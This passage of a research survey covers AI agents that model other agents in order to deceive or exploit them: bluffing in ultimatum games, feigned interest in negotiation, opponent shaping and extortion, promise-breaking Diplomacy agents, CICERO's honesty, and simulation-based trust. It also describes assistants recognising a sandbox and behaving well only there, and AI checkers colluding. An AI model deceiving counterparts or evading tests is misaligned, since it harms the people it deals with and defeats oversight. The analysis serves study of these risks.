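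The sender makes a high opening offer to seem unresponsive, though it might look like an attempt to appear generous. The receiver's only bargaining power is its ability to refuse, and it stops refusing once it believes that refusing is useless.

In the simulations, the receiver held the wrong belief for all 12 rounds. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's minimum was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. A receiver that is sure the offers are random expects about half the money in each round, so it would get roughly 0.3 per round in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

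This gap doesn't measure the harm done by the deception, because the false belief also raised the receiver's expectations. Against a simple sender with a minimum, the receiver would have spent several early rounds refusing offers and earning nothing. Compared with that outcome, the receiver's loss would probably be smaller, at least against the sender with the higher minimum.

The deception survived some changes to the setting. In the 2024 paper, Alon and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times with different random seeds, and also tried making all the non-random agents behave more erratically. The receiver still mistook the depth-one sender for a random one, though with less confidence. But in every version the receiver was an unusually easy target, because the sender knew its starting beliefs and could see everything it saw. The sender could therefore calculate exactly what the receiver believed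 after each offer. Agents in a real market would have to estimate those beliefs.

### When does the plan pay?

An agent that can model another mind still needs a reason to deceive it. Alon and colleagues conclude that deception in the fruit game came from combining the ability to model others with conflicting payoffs for the buyer and seller. The three-item example also has a conflict, because both agents want A and B. If P had no use for those items, S could just ask for them.

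The agent also needs a usable model of its opponent. A second game in the paper with the ultimatum simulations shows how a bluff can backfire without one. A row player and a column player play 12 rounds under one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. In each table, the column player loses nothing in one column and 4 points a round in another, and these two columns are swapped between the tables. The depth-one row player opens with the row that suits the wrong table. A depth-zero column player infers the wrong table and chooses the column that loses it 4 points. But the bluff depends on a row that loses the row player 2 points if the column player picks the third column. A depth-two column player recognises the bluff and takes those 2 points every round. The row player, which cannot model such an opponent, attributes its losses to chance.

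An agent's model of another agent can also be too sophisticated. In the 2024 ultimatum simulations, a depth-two receiver expected every sender to be either a schemer or a random player. When it met a simple sender with a minimum, it saw opening offers too low for a schemer, concluded they were random, and accepted most of them. The sender would have improved its offers after a refusal, but the receiver rarely refused, so it never discovered its mistake. It earned little, although the sender had not deceived it.

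A usable model may not have to represent beliefs. Alon and colleagues describe a "black-box" form of deception, in which the deceiver learns how the victim responds to different inputs without knowing anything about how it makes decisions. Agent S only needs the 70% figure, which it could get from records of past negotiations. Trial and error can also be enough, as with trained negotiators that came to feign interest in items they did not want. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), which tests AI models that process images and text, treats deception as impossible for an agent that cannot represent and manipulate what the other believes. These cases suggest that this is too strict as a guide to behaviour. However, black-box deception usually requires many interactions with a victim that doesn't adapt.

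*Readable Minds* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing poker, similarly distinguishes two kinds of bluff. In a simple bluff, the agent raises with a weak hand whoever the opponent is. In the other kind, it raises because its opponent model predicts that this particular player will fold. Agents with expert poker knowledge made significantly more bluffs of the second kind than agents without it. Agents were often reasoning in ways such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through" within 14 to 20 hands.

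A manipulative plan also requires the partner to observe something the planner controls and treat it as evidence. In the fruit game, a more sceptical seller at depth two treats less of the buyer's behaviour as evidence. It knows that a scheming buyer would choose a nearby apple regardless of taste, so it learns nothing from that choice and prices both fruits the same. In the derivation, ∂b_P/∂π_S is then zero. The seller still treats a long walk to a fruit as strong evidence, because walking that far would be a lot of effort for a bluff. A buyer at depth three anticipates this scepticism and has little opportunity left to deceive the seller.

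Finally, the chance of detection has to be low. Suppose P has some chance of discovering that S does not want C, and always refuses if it finds out. With a 20% chance of discovery, the probability that P accepts falls from 70% to 56%, and the lie is worth 5.6, less than the honest opening. In this example, honesty is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above one in seven. In a longer relationship, the threshold would be lower if P punished an exposed lie by refusing to deal with S again.

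Both simulated games made detection difficult. The ultimatum receiver could not conceive of the kind of sender it faced, and the players in the row-and-column game did not learn their payoffs until the end. Alon and colleagues try to remove the first obstacle by adding an anomaly detector, which can signal that something is wrong without explaining what.

### Why does full cooperation favour disclosure?

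An agent can use the same calculation in a fully cooperative game. Suppose the items are worth the same as before, but S and P each receive the total value of their division. The best division gives A and B to S and C to P, for a total of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. If S describes its values honestly, P can work this out and agree. If S claims that C is worth 6 to it, P will hand C over as well, and the total falls to 10. S therefore tells the truth and gets the same division that it lied to get before.

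In the chain of derivatives for a cooperative game, S's message can still change P's belief, and that belief can still change P's actions, but S's reward is now highest when P acts on accurate information. Alon and colleagues therefore expect agents in cooperative games to influence each other largely by revealing what the other does not know. *Belief Without Behavior* builds the same contrast into its experiment, where an agent that models the other's beliefs makes its nonverbal signals as clear as possible when the two cooperate and sends misleading signals when they compete for a reward.

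An agent may still deceive a partner that shares its rewards, because the partner may use accurate information badly. For example, someone might tell a colleague who is always ten minutes late that a 10:00 meeting starts at 9:50, and both would benefit if the colleague arrived on time. An agent that modelled its partner's habits could find the same solution.

Many hidden-role games mix cooperation and conflict, so an agent may want to reveal its role to its allies but hide it from its opponents. An agent that keeps a single estimate of what everyone believes can't plan for the two groups separately. Sane and colleagues, who study this problem in the game Avalon, therefore train an additional component to estimate what each observer thinks the agent can see. The agent can then look for actions that inform its allies without informing its opponents.

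## When does simulation help both sides?

Being predictable can help an agent, although in most of the examples so far the agent that simulates gains at the expense of the one it simulates. An honest agent may lose business because customers can't tell it from a dishonest one, just as the owner of a good used car may fail to sell it. If customers could run a copy of the agent to see what it would do, they would have a reason to trust it.

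*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this idea mathematically. In an ordinary two-player game, one player can also pay a fixed cost c to learn what the other will do, and then choose the best response. The other player knows about this option, but either can't tell whether it has been used or can't react. The model suits AI agents better than people, because a customer with access to an agent's source code could run the agent in a sandbox first.

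### A trust game

Suppose a company offers an investor an AI assistant to manage her savings. She can trust it or walk away. The company secretly decides whether the assistant will cooperate, so that both sides share the profits, or defect and take her money. The investor's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
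| Investor walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the investor doesn't trust the assistant. If she did, the company would earn 2 if the assistant defected and only 1 if it cooperated. She expects the assistant to defect, so she walks away and both sides get 0.

Suppose the investor can pay c = 0.1 to simulate the assistant and learn which action it will take. If it will cooperate, she trusts it, and otherwise she walks away. In an equilibrium with trust, both sides have to randomise. If she always simulated, the company would always cooperate, but then she could save the 0.1 by trusting the assistant without simulating it. If she always did that, the company would defect.

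Let q be the probability that the assistant cooperates. The investor's expected payoffs are:

- **Trusting blindly:** q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
- **Simulating:** q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 − c = q − c

She will mix the two only if they are equally good. Setting 2q − 1 = q − c gives q = 1 − c = 0.9, and she earns 0.8 either way.

Let s be the probability that she simulates. The rest of the time she trusts blindly. The company's expected payoffs are:

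- **Cooperating:** 1, because she trusts the assistant whether or not she has checked it
- **Defecting:** s × 0 + (1 − s) × 2 = 2(1 − s)

These are equal when s = 1/2, and the company then earns 1. So simulation raises the investor's payoff from 0 to 0.8 and the company's from 0 to 1. The investor still loses her money 5% of the time, when she trusts blindly and the assistant defects.

The old outcome also remains possible. If the assistant cooperates no more than 10% of the time, checking it isn't worth the 0.1 it costs, so the investor walks away. The company then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. The players may therefore not reach the better equilibrium, even though the model shows that it exists.

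In the 2023 paper's example, the investor has 100,000 dollars, cooperation makes a profit of 50,000 to share equally, and a programmer charges 7,000 to simulate the assistant. If the assistant defects, the company takes all 150,000. In the equilibrium with trust, the assistant defects 7% of the time and the investor simulates five times in six. She expects to gain 16,250 dollars and the company 25,000. She has to simulate more often than in the simpler game because defection pays the company six times as much as cooperation, instead of twice as much.

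### What happens in other games?

In the simple trust game, the company defects with probability c, the cost of simulation, while the investor simulates half the time whatever the cost. Lowering the cost from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the company's defection rate from 10% to 1% but doesn't change how often the investor simulates. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly, the simulator's probabilities stay constant as the cost changes, while the other player's change linearly. This is because the simulator has to keep the other player indifferent, and the cost of simulation doesn't affect the other player's payoffs.

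If the company's assistant defects 10% of the time, checking saves the investor a loss of 1 in one case out of ten. That is worth 0.1 on average, which is exactly what checking costs her. If checking costs more than 0.5, it isn't worthwhile at any defection rate, and the equilibrium with trust disappears.

Constant checking can also be a poor choice when agents deal with each other repeatedly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as reduced monitoring and finds that trust promotes cooperation most when the temptation to defect is large.

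Kovařík and colleagues' main positive theorem covers generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action in advance. In every such game, except some with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any they had before, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The simulated player mostly takes the action it would have committed to, and the chance of being simulated makes that commitment believable.

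Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players is co-NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large game. But when simulation uses few resources and the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

### Can simulation make both sides worse off?

In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator, at the other player's expense. Suppose one player picks a number and pays the other for guessing it. The first player gains nothing from being predictable.

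The simulator can also be the one who loses. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. Without simulation, the column player chooses Left and the row player answers with Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium, in which the column player can commit to the tougher choice, Right, because they expect the row player to see it and answer with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2.

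In a third game, both players lose. One person invites another to start a business together. If the partner accepts, each earns 100, and the partner puts the money in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first person can then try to guess the password. A correct guess raises the first person's payoff to 200 and leaves the partner with −10, while a wrong guess sends the first person to prison, for a payoff of −999.

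There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail and the business goes ahead. But if the first person can cheaply simulate the partner's choice of password, stealing the money becomes the best plan. The partner foresees this and refuses to join, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. The first person would be better off without the ability to simulate, because the partner would not believe a promise not to use it. Kovařík and colleagues show by example that this can happen, but do not characterise all the games in which it does.

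In some games, both players do best when simulation has a moderate cost. This can happen when the deal would be unfair to the simulator if it never simulated, unfair to the other player if it always did, and either player can refuse to take part.

### What if the simulated agent can randomise?

The 2023 model assumes that a simulation reveals the action the other player will take, including the result of any random draw. This is a strong assumption, because an agent could use a physical source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict. A copy in a sandbox might then cooperate while the original defects.

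*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals only the probability of each of the other player's actions (their mixed strategy). In rock-paper-scissors, learning that a program plays each move a third of the time doesn't help the simulator win. Under the 2023 assumption, the simulator would know the program's next move and win every round.

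This difference is enough to destroy trust in the investor's game. Suppose the company plans to supply an assistant that always cooperates.

1. It could supply one that cooperates 99% of the time instead. An investor who simulated it would still trust it, so the company would gain.
2. The same reasoning applies at 98%, 97% and so on. At 55%, trusting earns the investor 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, which only just covers the cost of simulation.
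3. The company can go lower still. Once she has paid the 0.1, she can't get it back, so she will trust any assistant that cooperates at least 50% of the time.
4. At 50%, she expects to gain nothing from trusting, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. Without the threat of a check, the company prefers an assistant that always defects, and she walks away.

The 2025 paper generalises this result. If the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding, and never picks a response when another would be better for both players, this kind of simulation cannot add an equilibrium that is better for both. The simulated player can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, and respond to that one just well enough to leave the simulator with the minimum she could have guaranteed herself. She then has nothing to gain from simulating. The result covers the trust game because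 the assistant acts only after the investor has trusted it.

Simulation can still help if the investor has a cautious option that the assistant can't distinguish from full trust. For example, she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Kovařík and colleagues use these payoffs, in thousands of dollars:

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
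| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The company can again lower the probability of cooperation, q, but not as far. After a simulation, the investor is indifferent between full and partial trust when 20q − 100(1 − q) = 10q − 25(1 − q), which gives q = 75/85, or about 88%. Below that, she switches to partial trust, and the company earns less. At 88%, she expects to gain about 5,900 dollars, enough to pay for a simulation.

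In equilibrium, the company usually supplies the 88% assistant but occasionally supplies one that always defects. The investor sometimes simulates and otherwise chooses partial trust. If simulation costs 2,000 dollars, the indifference conditions imply that the company supplies the defector 8% of the time and the investor simulates about 31% of the time. The investor then expects to gain about 3,400 dollars and the company about 17,200, whereas neither would gain anything without simulation.

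This works because partial trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk: the investor could gain 10 or lose 25, compared with 20 or 100 under full trust. The company must also earn enough from full trust to want to keep it. If partial trust only scaled down the gains and losses of full trust equally, the investor could get the same effect by trusting fully some of the time and walking away the rest.

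Simulation can also help when the players have to agree on a project as well as trust each other. Suppose the investor and the company prefer different projects and accomplish nothing useful if they choose differently. The company could supply an assistant for the investor's favourite project most of the time and one for its own the rest of the time. The investor can learn which assistant she is facing by simulating it, so she has a reason to pay for simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this can create an equilibrium better for both than staying out, provided that the company would lose enough from a breakdown of trust within a project.

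Randomness can protect privacy when the simulator can't predict its outcome. In the password game, a simulation that reveals only probabilities doesn't expose a password the partner generates at random, so the business can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to build games in which the weaker kind of simulation benefits both players and the stronger kind does not. Which kind is better therefore depends on whether the randomness hides a planned defection or a legitimate secret.

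### How does this differ from manipulation?

In the trust game, the investor simulates the assistant to learn what it will do, then decides whether to deal with it. She sends no message, and the company can avoid an unfavourable result by cooperating. A manipulative agent instead uses simulation to choose its messages, as in the four-step loop.

Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, analyse this second use. A seller knows the quality of a product but not exactly what would convince the buyer. Before committing to a rule for what to tell the buyer, the seller can ask a simulator of the buyer a limited number of questions.

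Suppose a lamp has a 30% chance of working, and a buyer gains 1 from a working lamp and loses 1 from a broken one. The buyer will therefore buy if the chance that the lamp works is at least 50%. The seller knows whether the lamp works, but not whether the buyer requires a 50% or a 75% chance, and considers the two equally likely. The seller's best rule is to recommend every working lamp and one in seven broken ones. Three quarters of recommended lamps then work, so either type of buyer accepts them, and the seller makes a sale 40% of the time.

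If a simulator reveals that the buyer requires only a 50% chance that a lamp works, the seller can recommend three in seven of the broken lamps. Sales rise to 60%, but half of the recommended lamps are now broken, and the buyer's expected gain falls from 0.2 to zero. This happens without deception, because the buyer knows the seller's rule and draws the right conclusion from each recommendation. A seller who lies about its rule, or invents another customer, could take more from the buyer.

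The theorems about trust also depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. The company might show the investor one program and deploy another, or the assistant might recognise the sandbox and behave well only there. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that safety tests may likewise become uninformative as AI systems get better at recognising them.

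A benefit to both agents can also come at someone else's expense. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, find that programs with more information about each other can sustain more cooperation, but worry that AI agents meant to check one another could use that information to collude. Language models can already play these games by writing programs that read and adapt to each other's code, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) shows. Negotiation experiments have also found joint gains when both sides simulate.

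An investor can use the same simulator to check the assistant's conduct, by running a copy under the conditions of the real deal, or to select a message, by trying 50 different requests on the copy until one persuades it to hand over the company's money. The trust theorems do not cover the second use, because their simulator can only observe the other player's choice and respond to it.

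## What have agents built to plan against others done?

Programs that try out messages on a simulated partner, as the investor does with her 50 requests, have existed since at least 2017. Researchers have also trained agents on the results of many interactions, so that the agents repeat what worked without simulating anything when they act. The systems from before 2025 are much less capable than current language models, but their designers described the planning in detail, which makes it easier to see where misleading behaviour could have come from.

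### Feigned interest in worthless items

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied negotiations in which two parties divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate the negotiators. The network learned to predict both sides' messages, so it could later simulate its partner.

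This imitator gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies. In reward training, the network practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, and messages that led to high scores became more likely. With rollouts, the network planned during the negotiation. It drafted 10 candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. A fourth system combined the two remedies. The table gives each system's average score, followed by its partner's.

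| System | Against the imitator | Against people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The combined system did very well against the imitator. It also outscored the people it met, but its average of 4.6 was no better than the imitator's 4.7 because so many of its negotiations failed. It often repeated the same demand in different words. The imitator, which the system had planned and practised against, tended to give in to this, while people preferred to walk away with nothing.

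In one negotiation, the combined system valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It opened by offering the person a ball in return for all the other items, including four books it had no use for. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The system got 10 points and the person got 6. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which their models feigned interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. They concluded that the agents had learned to deceive simply by trying to achieve their goals. (The person in this example wasn't entirely candid either, and claimed that the ball would give them nothing when it was worth 2 points.)

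The example doesn't show that the feint made a difference. If the system had asked for only the hats at the start, the deal would have been worth the same 6 points to the person, who might well have accepted.

It is also unclear whether rollouts or reward training produced the behaviour. Lewis and colleagues give a reason to suspect rollouts. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a model that imitated them would rarely choose a deceptive message, but a planner would choose one if it led to a high simulated score. However, rollouts can only select from the 10 messages the network drafts. Reward training changes those drafts, so it could lead the network to feign interest even without simulation.

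The printed example comes from the system that used both methods, and the paper does not count feints for any individual system, including the imitator. People often ask for more than they want and then back down, so the network could have learned some of its feints from its training data. Separating the causes would require counting feints in all four systems under the same conditions.

The combined system had another habit that is easier to trace to its predictions. It would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human data, such messages usually came at the end of a negotiation, and the partner rarely argued further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the system therefore predicted that this opening would get its offer accepted. If so, the false signal of agreement came from an error in the opponent model, and it worked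 better in simulation than on real people.

### Steering how another agent learns

Rollouts predict what a partner will do later in the same conversation, while opponent shaping accounts for how the partner will learn from the interaction. Researchers have mostly tested opponent shaping in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version *LOQA* (2024) uses, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score for that round by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

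An ordinary learning agent adjusts its policy to do well against the other player's present policy. When both players learn this way, they usually end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA, that looks one step further ahead:

- **Ordinary learner:** adjust θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂)
- **LOLA:** adjust θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that determine each player's policy, V₁ is the first player's expected reward, and Δθ₂ is the change the second player's next learning step will make to θ₂. This change depends on how the first player behaves. LOLA accounts for this dependence, so it favours behaviour that teaches the other player to act in ways that benefit LOLA.

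The result can be good for both sides. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat, where each is very likely to cooperate if the other has just cooperated and to defect if the other has just defected.

But shaping can also produce a much less equal arrangement. Suppose the first player never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with probability c after the other has cooperated. Each time the second player cooperates, it loses 1 point and can expect 2c points in return, so it will learn to cooperate as long as c is above one half. Tit-for-tat is the case where c is 1, and both players average −1. If c is 0.6, a partner that always cooperates averages −2 − 1 + 1.2 = −1.8, while the first player averages −2 + 2 − 0.6 = −0.6. Mutual defection would give each player −2, so the first player gains 1.4 points a round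 and its partner gains 0.2.

This is an example of zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that guarantees its user a fixed, larger share of whatever the two players gain over mutual defection. Here the user gains seven times as much as the partner, however often the partner cooperates. The partner still does best by always cooperating.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, an agent that learned a close approximation of this strategy by itself. The paper describes it as the first known learning algorithm to do so. M-FOS treats the opponent's learning process as a second, longer game. It plays an episode, the opponent updates its policy, and they play again. M-FOS learns from its total reward over all the episodes, so it can give up reward early on if that leads the opponent to learn a policy that earns M-FOS more later.

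Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated fairly reliably. It then alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the opponent's behaviour swung back and forth in response. LOLA had scored only −1.30 to its opponent's −1.52, even with a perfect model of how the opponent learned. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they settled on cooperation.

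*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that M-FOS needs no explicit opponent model and no access to its opponent's learning rule. It also sends no messages, so it cannot lie. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" how another player learns, but these experiments show exploitation more clearly than manipulation. M-FOS takes advantage of its opponent's assumption that the other player's behaviour is fixed.

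LOLA makes a similar mistake by assuming that its opponents are ordinary learners that will not try to shape it in return. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant".

These algorithms did not transfer easily to language models, because they required heavy computation or types of network that language models do not use. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the approach in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which they describe as the first study of its kind. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its network after each episode, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, which gave it indirect evidence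 that its opponent was changing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, while the shaper led its opponent into outcomes that the shaper could exploit. It did the same in two other competitive games. In games where cooperation paid, the same method helped the players coordinate and raised their combined reward. The players communicated only through single-token moves, usually letters such as C or D, so the experiment does not show whether a language model can shape another through conversation. Shaping also depended on the opponent retraining between episodes. A negotiator whose network stays fixed could still change its behaviour by keeping notes on past deals, but Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test that kind of learning.

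### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then move at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. An agent that simulates the next turn can therefore work out what it would gain by breaking a promise.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that make formal agreements instead of talking. One set of rules lets two players agree not to attack each other, and the other has them agree on exactly what each will do next turn. An agent simulates what would happen under possible agreements and looks for one that leaves both sides better off than no deal, with the gains balanced between them. When agreements were binding, these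 negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate.

Kramár and colleagues then made the agreements non-binding and added agents that could break them, called deviators. The simplest deviator ignores its agreements when it chooses a move. The more sophisticated one runs the four-step loop on its moves. Its candidate moves usually include some that break the agreement. It simulates the next turn many times for each candidate, assuming its partner will keep the agreement.

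The deviators that planned in this way won two to three times as often as the negotiators that kept every agreement. Deviators that just ignored their agreements also did significantly better than the honest negotiators, so much of the advantage came from being free to break promises while others had to keep theirs. Planning added to that advantage.

Under the causal-game definition of deception, which requires intent, the deviators' behaviour looks more like breaking a promise than making a false one. They reached agreements in the same way as the honest negotiators and considered breaking them only when it was time to move. An agreement made partners easier to exploit, but the deviators did not make it for that purpose. The researchers designed these agents to consider betrayal, so their behaviour is not evidence that agents come up with it unprompted.

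Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a player for the rest of the game once it had broken an agreement with them. Others actively punished it, by choosing moves according to

own estimated chance of winning − α × the deviator's estimated chance of winning

With α = 1, a punisher gave equal weight to stopping the deviator and to winning. Punishment was the stronger defence. When punishers outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishers.

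The researchers then looked for the best way to break agreements in a game with six punishers. They gave one deviator two thresholds, so that it would keep every agreement until it could gain enough immediately by breaking one and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They adjusted these thresholds over tens of thousands of games. Under the non-aggression rules, the best version kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. Under the exact-move rules, it kept 99.7% and won only 1.0% more often.

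Kramár and colleagues present this as evidence that sanctions lead to mostly truthful communication. That describes the averages fairly, but the deviator chose favourable moments for its few betrayals. Under the non-aggression rules, it first broke an agreement at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, while an average player would win about one in seven of these seven-player games. Because of the timing, the betrayals did not cause all of those wins. Still, an auditor who checked a random sample of the deviator's agreements would probably conclude that it was completely reliable.

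The defence also depends on the punishers continuing to punish, which leaves them worse off each time. If many agents break agreements, a punisher might do better to stop punishing or to break agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe the arrangement as only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games against the same players, or reputations that carry over between games, could make it more stable.

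### Was CICERO honest?

Meta developed CICERO to play Diplomacy in ordinary English. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games against 82 people without telling them it was an AI, as *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

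CICERO had a language model to write messages and a separate planner to choose moves. The planner predicted each player's policy by assuming that the player would try to win but would also act somewhat like a typical person in that position:

U = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of policy π to the player, τ is a policy learned from human games, and D measures how far π departs from τ. With a larger λ, the predicted player acts more like the humans in those games and gives less weight to expected value. τ depends on the conversation as well as the board, so the planner could predict that a different message would lead to different moves.

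The planner then gave the language model an "intent", made up of a move for CICERO and a move for the person it was talking to. CICERO's move was the one it actually planned to make. For the other player, the planner chose the move that was best for CICERO among those the person seemed likely to make or would benefit from. The language model had learned to write messages that matched such intents. The researchers labeled its training messages with intents by using a model trained only on situations in which a player did not appear to be lying.

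This design ruled out the most direct route to deception. CICERO did not search over false plans for one that would fool its partner. It did, however, simulate the effects of its messages. Before sending one, it predicted how all the players would act after reading it, and it discarded the message if it lowered the expected value of CICERO's planned move. The purpose was to avoid revealing too much, for example by telling a player which of their territories CICERO was about to attack. (Other researchers later used CICERO's value function to detect lies.)

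CICERO could therefore mislead people in other ways. A player who heard nothing about an attack might reasonably assume that none was coming, which is the same problem as a seller's silence about a reservation price. CICERO could also break a sincere promise, because it recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message and gave only a small weight (λ = 0.003) to staying consistent with the conversation when it chose its final move. The language model also sometimes generated messages that contradicted the plan.

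Bakhtin and colleagues claim that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. In their closest test of this, experts judged unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. They rated about 93% as consistent with CICERO's plan for its next moves, compared with 83% when the language model was given no intended moves. In a separate test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them. These figures support the claim that CICERO usually said what it was planning at the time. They don't measure how often it kept its word, and the main paper gives no count of broken promises in the 40 games.

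The forum post *human level full press diplomacy some bare facts* reports that CICERO was apparently more honest than most human players. It cites the former world champion Andrew Goff, who suggested that CICERO had become more honest over time, as strong human players do. Goff co-wrote the CICERO paper, so his view is informed but not independent.

Later critics focused on how well CICERO communicated. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes two dozen games between CICERO and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. The researchers translated the messages into a formal notation to separate tactics from other kinds of talk. CICERO still consistently outplayed people, but the researchers questioned whether it had mastered communication, which distinguishes the best human players. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee (2024) sums up the same study for the University of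 Southern California, where some of the researchers worked, saying that AI players dominate the game but negotiation is not their strength.

If tactics explain most of CICERO's success, its results are weak evidence about persuasion, whether honest or deceptive. The planner also evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves, not on CICERO's later relationship with a player. It therefore could not have planned an elaborate deception, such as building up someone's trust for ten turns in order to betray them.

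### Bargaining with large language models

The price-bargaining agent that Liu and colleagues built in 2026 runs on general language models, which are far more capable than the networks in these earlier systems. It can adapt to a new opponent without further training. In the main experiments, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so any deal between those prices divided a surplus of 20. The two sides had up to ten turns to agree. On each of its turns, the agent ran the four-step loop with five candidate messages, simulating the rest of the negotiation for each.

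A language model given only the record of earlier negotiations does not necessarily get better at negotiating. When Liu and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times, they usually performed about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The simulating agent improved more than any alternative the researchers compared it with.

They also tried the method with three other language models. The table shows how much the method increased each model's reward in the price game, compared with the same model without simulation.

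| Model | Gain as buyer | Gain as seller | Gain in money, if the figures are percentages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.02 ± 1.51 | 2.80 ± 2.06 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Qwen3 | 10.04 ± 2.03 | 18.54 ± 2.46 | 2.0 and 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.80 ± 1.68 | 14.74 ± 3.13 | 1.0 and 2.9 |

The original table does not state a unit, but percentage points are more plausible than amounts of money because the paper's graphs divide rewards by 20. If the figures are percentage points, the Qwen seller gained about 3.7 out of a possible 20, a substantial share of the surplus, while Claude gained only about 0.6 in either role. If they are amounts of money, the Qwen seller gained 18.54 out of 20, so it must have earned almost nothing without simulation.

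Simulating the negotiations in separate steps also worked better than asking a model to imagine them all in a single response. Separate steps raised the Qwen seller's reward by 18.54 and the Llama seller's by 14.74, compared with 11.12 and 5.28 for a single response. But separate simulations use many more tokens. With Gemini, the first four candidates gave most of the benefit and took about 11 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Using ten candidates took about 29 times as many and added very little.

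Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an inaccurate opponent model can distort the agent's predictions. Let ε be the largest error at a given turn in the probability that the model assigns to any set of replies. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for any plan

|predicted reward − real reward| ≤ sum of ε over the opponent's remaining turns

Errors add up from turn to turn rather than multiply, so if an opponent model is off by at most 0.05 at each of five turns, its estimate for a plan is off by at most 0.25, or 5 units of money in the price game.

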